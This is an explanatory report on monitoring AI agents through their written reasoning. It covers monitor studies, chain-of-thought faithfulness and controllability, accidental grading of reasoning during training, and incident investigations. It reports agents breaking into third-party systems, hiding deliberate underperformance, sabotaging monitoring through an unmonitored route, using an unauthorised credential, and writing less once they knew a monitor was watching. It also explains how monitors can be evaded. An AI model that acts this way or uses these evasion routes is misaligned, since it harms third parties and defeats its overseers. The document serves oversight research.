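An agent's reasoning trace may show whether the four commands in the build example are part of a repair or a theft, because agents often write down what they are about to do and why. The notes below are invented, but an agent could write any of them just before the same upload.

| Note before the upload | Likely explanation | What a reviewer should still check |
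|---|---|---|
| "The engineer wants the failed output. Sending it to the team's account." | An honest repair | The engineer's request and the owner of the account |
| "The configuration file asks for a copy of this folder at the support address." | Planted instructions | The text of the file |
| "These are customer records. I'll name the archive 'build logs' so nobody looks." | A deliberate theft | The archive's contents and destination |
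| "Uploading archive." | Unknown | Everything the command left open |

None of these notes is proof, because an agent that writes about the team's account may have picked the wrong account or may be giving a false reason. But even a mistaken note can show a reviewer what the agent seems to have believed, which no system log records.

Reasoning can also reveal a plan early. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes the agent that left the first note on Artifactory in May: "Could communicate by uploading note 'anyone found softtrace?' but likely no." The command alone would have shown an agent saving a small file to a package service.

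### Monitors that read actions, reasoning or both

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used one AI model to look for reward hacking by another during programming tasks (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, March 2025). They found that a monitor given the agent's reasoning could be far more effective than one given only its actions and outputs. The older, less capable GPT-4o could effectively monitor o3-mini, which is useful because a company testing its newest model may have only weaker models that it trusts to do the checking.

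*Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study from December 2025, extended the comparison to a wider set of tests. In some, the researchers changed the agent's surroundings, for example by adding a hint, and asked the monitor whether the change had influenced the answer. In others, the monitor had to work out which steps the agent had taken, or whether the result had a certain property, such as containing code written to cheat a test.

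The study's score multiplies the detection rate by the share of harmless cases that the monitor does not flag. A monitor that detects 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 10% of harmless cases would score 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, while one that guessed at random would score 0.25. Monitors that saw only actions did moderately well. Monitors that saw only the reasoning did significantly better, even without the tool calls or final answers, and monitors that saw everything did best. Agents also tended to be easier to monitor when they reasoned at greater length.

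This score weights both kinds of error equally, so it is a poor guide to choosing a monitor for everyday use. A monitor with a 70% detection rate and a 0.1% false positive rate would score only 0.70. But in the earlier example of a million runs, it would wrongly flag about 1,000, compared with about 100,000 for the monitor that scored 0.81.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) repeats the tests and adds harder ones. Reading the reasoning still helped substantially, but for most lengths of reasoning, Astra's revealed less than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also wrote less reasoning, and sometimes none.

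Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, but this did not always mean that Astra behaved better. In one test, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and Astra hid them more clumsily. OpenAI concluded that Astra was no less inclined than Sol to hide what it was doing.

Other tests measured whether a monitor could catch Astra after OpenAI had instructed it to misbehave:

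| What Astra did | Detected from reasoning alone | Detected from reasoning and actions |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked a decoy server, without being told of a monitor | 100% | 100% |
| Attacked the decoy after learning that a monitor read its reasoning | Substantially less than 100% | 100% |
| Escaped from a sandbox as a secret side task | Sometimes missed, especially when Astra reasoned little | No successful evasion |
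| Deliberately failed questions and hid the fact | Less than 11% | Close to 0% |
| Deliberately failed programming tasks and hid the fact | 0% | 2.1% |

How much the written reasoning helps a monitor depends on how incriminating the actions are. A monitor that sees an agent break into a decoy server barely needs the reasoning, because the break-in is suspicious by itself. A wrong answer to a question looks the same whether the agent failed on purpose or did not know, so almost all the evidence of intent must come from the reasoning. When OpenAI told Astra to hide its intent, that evidence nearly disappeared. OpenAI acknowledges that it probably could not reliably catch such deliberate failure.

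The last two rows also used different kinds of monitor. The one that read only the reasoning checked specifically for deliberate failure, while the one that read everything was the first layer of OpenAI's general monitoring system. A specialised monitor given the full record might do better.

The theft in the build example falls between these extremes. The actions are incriminating enough on their own if the monitor can find out what is in the archive and who owns the receiving account. Otherwise, the upload is as ambiguous as a wrong answer, and the reasoning matters much more.

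### When the explanation misleads the monitor

A plausible explanation can make a monitor less likely to flag an action. In another test, OpenAI gave Astra an ordinary programming job and a secret sabotage task, such as disabling monitoring. In one run, Astra sent a request to a model through an unmonitored route while continuing its legitimate work. It described the change as a small, permitted test, and a specialised monitor that could see both its reasoning and its actions did not flag it.

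Such cases were rare. A monitor with access to everything caught nearly all the sabotage in this test, but OpenAI had designed it to catch as much as possible with little concern for false alarms. The system OpenAI uses in practice also has to rank its alerts, and only the highest-priority ones page the security team. Astra sometimes avoided triggering a highest-priority alert.

Ben-Levi and colleagues found the same weakness in their monitors. A monitor should therefore treat the agent's reasoning as a claim to verify. In the build example, it could first judge the upload from the engineer's request, the archive's contents and the account's owner, and then check whether the agent's explanation fits those facts.

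### What the text can leave out

Researchers call reasoning faithful if it reflects what led to the model's answer or action. One test is to change the input and see whether the answer changes. OpenAI found that such a change shifted Astra's answers to one set of health questions, but the reasoning read as if Astra had reached those answers independently. A monitor reading this reasoning would have had trouble detecting the influence.

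An agent repairing a build could do the same. It might copy a folder because of text planted in the configuration file, but write only that making a backup is good practice.

An agent's wording also matters, because a monitor can miss a euphemism even if it isn't deliberate. When Astra got around a restriction in a programming test, it often described the workaround as a normal way to organise code, whereas Sol more openly called it a way to bypass the restriction. OpenAI does not consider Astra's wording necessarily deliberate.

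Astra can also control its reasoning much better than earlier models. OpenAI tested this by giving models a problem and an instruction about how to reason, such as to avoid certain words or use only lowercase letters. When the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one example, OpenAI asked a trivia question and told Astra to think about anything else. Astra wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk and then gave the correct answer.

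The UK AI Security Institute ran its own tests for the system card and found a similar change, with 93% compliance for Astra and 48% for Sol. Control weakened as the reasoning got longer. These tests measure what a model can do when asked, not what it does without being asked. The decoy server test is more worrying in this respect, because OpenAI had told Astra only that a monitor was reading its reasoning. Astra then wrote much less, and some of its successful attacks contained no reasoning.

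Six months earlier, in March 2026, OpenAI had described models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor", but warned that this could change if agents learned to reshape their reasoning when they knew someone was monitoring it.

### Why difficult work leaves a trace

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues for preserving readable reasoning. It acknowledges that a monitor with access to the reasoning would still miss some misbehaviour, as all other known oversight methods do. But it describes the opportunity to monitor reasoning as unusual and possibly fragile, and asks developers to take monitoring into account when deciding how to build and train models.

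*Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) gives the main technical reason for optimism about monitoring written reasoning. The models behind current agents can do only a limited amount of computation before producing each token. To solve a problem with many dependent steps, they have to write down intermediate results and read them back, much as a person does long division on paper, so they can't leave this reasoning out.

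OpenAI tested whether models can conceal their reasoning from a monitor by giving them a programming job and a secret mathematics problem, and telling them to hide the answer in the finished code. It chose problems that Astra needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra solved some of them, but a monitor with access to its reasoning and actions always detected the secret work. OpenAI concluded that Astra probably cannot conceal complex reasoning inside innocent text, and that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to harmful tasks that don't require written reasoning.

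The test was easier for the monitor than a real case would be, because the monitor was already looking for irrelevant mathematics. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical essay from September 2026, raises the more basic objection that notes can help someone carry out a plan without revealing it. Someone planning a revolution can keep useful notes, such as train times, in a notebook that the secret police will read, as long as the notes never mention the revolution. Similarly, an agent planning a theft could write down folder sizes and network addresses that would be just as useful for a repair.

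This objection is persuasive. An agent doing a hard enough task has to write something down, but not necessarily the part that would reveal its purpose. Secret mathematics is unusual because the notes an agent needs for the work are also evidence of what it is doing.

Many harmful tasks are too easy to require notes, and the range of such tasks is growing. The UK AI Security Institute tested which mathematics competition problems models could solve without writing any reasoning. It rated the problems' difficulty in minutes and found that Astra succeeds half the time at 30.9 minutes and Sol at 3.6 minutes. It cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result. But the four commands in the build example require far less thought than a competition problem, so an agent could steal the data without writing anything about it.

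Schulz (2025) proposes a safety argument with two parts. A developer would show that a model lacks dangerous abilities when it can't write out its reasoning, and that a monitor would detect any dangerous ability that depends on the written reasoning. If both were true, the argument would cover every case. Astra's results make the first part harder to establish, and the notebook objection applies to the second.

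### When training reaches the reasoning

Training usually rewards a model for good results. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explains in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the company tries not to reward or penalise the reasoning itself, because a model judged only on outcomes has no direct incentive to keep bad ideas out of its reasoning. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that when researchers penalised "bad thoughts", most of the misbehaviour continued, but the models hid their intent.

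In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally broken this rule. During part of the training of several recent models, the AI graders that scored the models' work could also read the models' reasoning. For one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the runs. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* assesses the evidence about the effects. (CoT means chain of thought, and RL means reinforcement learning, or training with rewards.)

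OpenAI found no easily measured difference in the scores when graders could read the reasoning, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant through the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found that the mistake had not affected that model's monitorability score. It did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI that serious damage is unlikely, but describes how these checks could miss it. Suppose a model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected runs, and the grader marked it down only in those. That is 0.1% of 1.5% of all runs, or about 15 in a million. (The review's figure is ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) Average scores would hardly change, but in a very large training programme the model might still learn to stop mentioning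 this desire. It would probably remain easy to monitor in other respects, so its overall score would stay the same.

The review says OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern that the disclosure would otherwise have caused. It tentatively puts the chance that the training suppressed signs of this kind at 3%. This estimate is a subjective judgement that relies partly on trusting OpenAI's account.

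Anthropic has made similar mistakes on a larger scale. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, an error exposed about 8% of the reasoning to the reward process while Anthropic was training Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate, smaller error had also affected Opus 4.6, and Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have changed its procedures after noticing it.

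Even a company that avoids these errors can affect a model's reasoning indirectly. Rewarding polished answers can change the reasoning before them, and a new model trained on an older model's writing may pick up its habits. Redwood Research thinks either effect could matter more than OpenAI's small amount of accidental grading. Pachocki adds that agents now mix reasoning with messages to people and other agents. Developers have to grade many of those messages during training, so it is becoming harder to keep training from affecting the reasoning.

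### Whether newer models think outside the text

Tests by OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute indicate that Astra does more of its work without written reasoning than earlier OpenAI models did. The cause is disputed. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, the news outlet The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, a technique in which a model processes the same text several times before writing anything. A monitor that reads text can't see this extra processing because it happens in the model's internal numbers.

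The report alarmed many safety researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion, pointed out that the investigators had relied heavily on the agents' reasoning. He argued that agents able to plan at length without writing could have used falsified tool calls to build an elaborate false account, and their transcripts would not have shown the plan.

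Pachocki replied within hours that the depth of computation in OpenAI's leading models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Several critics then softened their views, since a model of that depth still needs written reasoning for long problems. OpenAI attributes the decline in monitorability mainly to greater ability rather than to the new design, and says it is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning.

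According to the essay, greater ability probably isn't the whole explanation, because the decline was larger than earlier trends suggested. The essay also notes that OpenAI found in March that reinforcement learning made models less able to control their reasoning, but Astra became more able to control its reasoning during such training. These are good reasons to keep looking for another cause, but they don't identify one. If greater ability is the cause, the problem will be harder to fix, because each improvement in ability would tend to make models harder to monitor.

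OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that its models are aligned. It has not published the limit, so nobody outside the company can check whether a later model has crossed it.

### OpenAI's monitors before and after July

OpenAI was already reading the reasoning of agents doing ordinary work before the Hugging Face intrusion. ScatterAI's *OpenAI's Internal Coding Agents Are Already Being Monitored for Misalignment in Production* (2026), a newsletter item from March, describes monitors that searched the reasoning of the company's internal coding agents for signs of deception and other unwanted behaviour. By July, OpenAI was monitoring most of its employees' use of coding agents and many of the training runs for its leading models. It had not turned on these monitors for the tests that led to the intrusion.

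OpenAI describes the agents as "highly explicit" in their reasoning about trying to deceive the scorer. One agent wrote, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope."

However, searching for agents that recognised an ethical problem would not have been enough, because some of those agents refused to take part. One wrote that the activity on the message board was "clearly unethical. We won't." Another wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems and paused, but it carried on after a different agent posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline. A monitor that read the reasoning only up to the pause could have mistaken this agent for one that had refused. It would have needed to keep reading and compare what the agent wrote with what it did next.

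Since the intrusion, OpenAI has required reasoning monitors for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For Astra and similar models, the requirement also covers all other work with tools. OpenAI has extended similar monitoring to customers' use of Astra.

OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 tasks based on employees' use of Codex. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. In one flagged case, a user had asked Astra to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret credential from the service's settings and used it to read messages in Slack, a workplace chat service. The user had not clearly given Astra permission to use the credential.

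The lower number of flags probably reflects some real improvement, since Astra also did better in tests of whether it stayed within its permissions. But Astra's reasoning gives a monitor less information, so some of the difference could come from cases the monitor missed.

Outsiders often have less reasoning to read than OpenAI does, because they usually see only summaries. When the UK AI Security Institute tested Astra on long simulated hacking tasks, up to 80% of the summaries were missing. The institute warned that such gaps could undermine the monitoring it planned to do in its own hacking tests.

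### What a replay can show

OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged staff more than a day before the breach, which means by 10 July. This is useful evidence that the transcripts contained warning signs and that a monitor could detect them.

The replay is weaker evidence about the next incident, because OpenAI already knew what had happened in this one. When OpenAI reviewed earlier training and test runs, it improved its monitors' detection of the behaviour in the intrusion "using the hindsight of our investigation". It is unclear whether the system in the replay includes those improvements, but OpenAI also revised and expanded that system after the intrusion. Someone who has read thousands of messages about message boards and "poisoned" agents knows what to tell a monitor to look for, but the next group of agents may do something else.

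OpenAI also does not say how many false alarms the same system would have raised that week. That number matters especially in a hacking test, because even harmless reasoning there is full of plans to break into things. If the monitor had paged staff about dozens of ordinary runs, they might have dismissed the important one, as they had dismissed the port sweep in June.

The agents might also have behaved differently if these monitors had been running. The July transcripts come from runs without them, so a replay can't show how the agents would have responded to being monitored. Astra wrote less when OpenAI told it that a monitor was reading its reasoning.

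A live test would avoid most of these problems. OpenAI could freeze the monitor's settings and have a separate team plant unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour among ordinary runs, at times unknown to the staff on call. It could then count the missed cases and false alarms, and measure how long it took someone to stop each run. HOLMES was tested in much this way.

### Recklessness, mistaken belief and concealment

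Reasoning also helps investigators work out, after an incident, what the agent understood. Anthropic's assessment of its four break-ins, published in September 2026, describes one in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation, so it might have believed that no real person could download the package, although the command alone looks like a deliberate attack on strangers.

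A transcript with reasoning can help to separate three explanations:

| Explanation | What the transcript would contain |
|---|---|
| Mistaken belief | Claude has no good evidence that the systems are real, and acts as if they are simulated |
| Recklessness | Claude comes across such evidence, dismisses it or gives it too little weight, and continues |
| Concealment | Claude hides its actions from the people in charge, or plans to |

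Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and kept pursuing their tasks. It judged this behaviour misaligned, but found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. Clearer instructions and a properly isolated network would prevent many mistaken beliefs, but a reckless agent also needs training to stop when the evidence is uncertain.

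It isn't possible to tell for certain from the reasoning whether the models believed what they wrote. Pachocki argues that a model trained hard to achieve difficult goals can learn to adapt acceptable-sounding thoughts to justify actions it is already inclined to take. He suspects this happened in recent incidents involving another company's model, which he does not name. Such a model could use the thought "This is only a simulation" to justify its actions.

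The absence of concealment also calls for some caution, because one of the four incidents involved an early version of Opus 4.6, and Anthropic's training errors exposed some of that model's reasoning to the reward process. Nothing suggests that this changed what the model wrote during the incident, but a lack of incriminating thoughts is weaker evidence if training may have discouraged them. Investigators can also check the agent's actions, such as whether it deleted records or gave a false account of its work.

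The UK AI Security Institute found similar behaviour when it tested Astra in a simulation based on recent attacks on public software projects. Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. In a subset of runs chosen as more likely to go wrong, Astra always considered in its reasoning what the task allowed. It often asked for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies, including some it had recognised as automated.

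Those cases are hard to call mistakes about permission, and the commands alone would not have distinguished them from such mistakes. But Astra also frequently considered that the setting might be simulated, which it was. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that nobody can be harmed, the results are weaker evidence of what it would do in a real system. The institute is running further experiments to test this. One test would be to gradually strengthen the evidence that the setting is real and see whether the attacks stop.

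### Reading a model's internal activity

If a model can act without writing its reasons, a monitor may need to examine the model's computation. As a model reads and writes, it produces large sets of numbers, called activations, that represent what it is processing. Activation monitoring means training a monitor to read these numbers. In the build example, such a monitor might detect that the agent's activations represented customer data even if the agent had written only "Uploading archive."

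OpenAI is investigating this approach but acknowledges that it is uncertain whether this and its other efforts will keep future models monitorable. Pachocki sees great value in combining the approach with monitors that read the reasoning. For now, OpenAI depends mainly on the reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes Korbak, who wrote in comments on Astra that reasoning monitors had "no good substitute now".

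Reviewers can't easily check the conclusions of a monitor that reads a model's internal numbers. They can compare an agent's written reasoning with its commands and find contradictions, but they can't read the numbers to see whether the monitor interpreted them correctly. Researchers can test the monitor on cases where they already know what the model is hiding, such as the deliberate failures that OpenAI asked Astra to conceal. Those cases would be a demanding test, because monitors that read Astra's words and actions missed nearly all of them.
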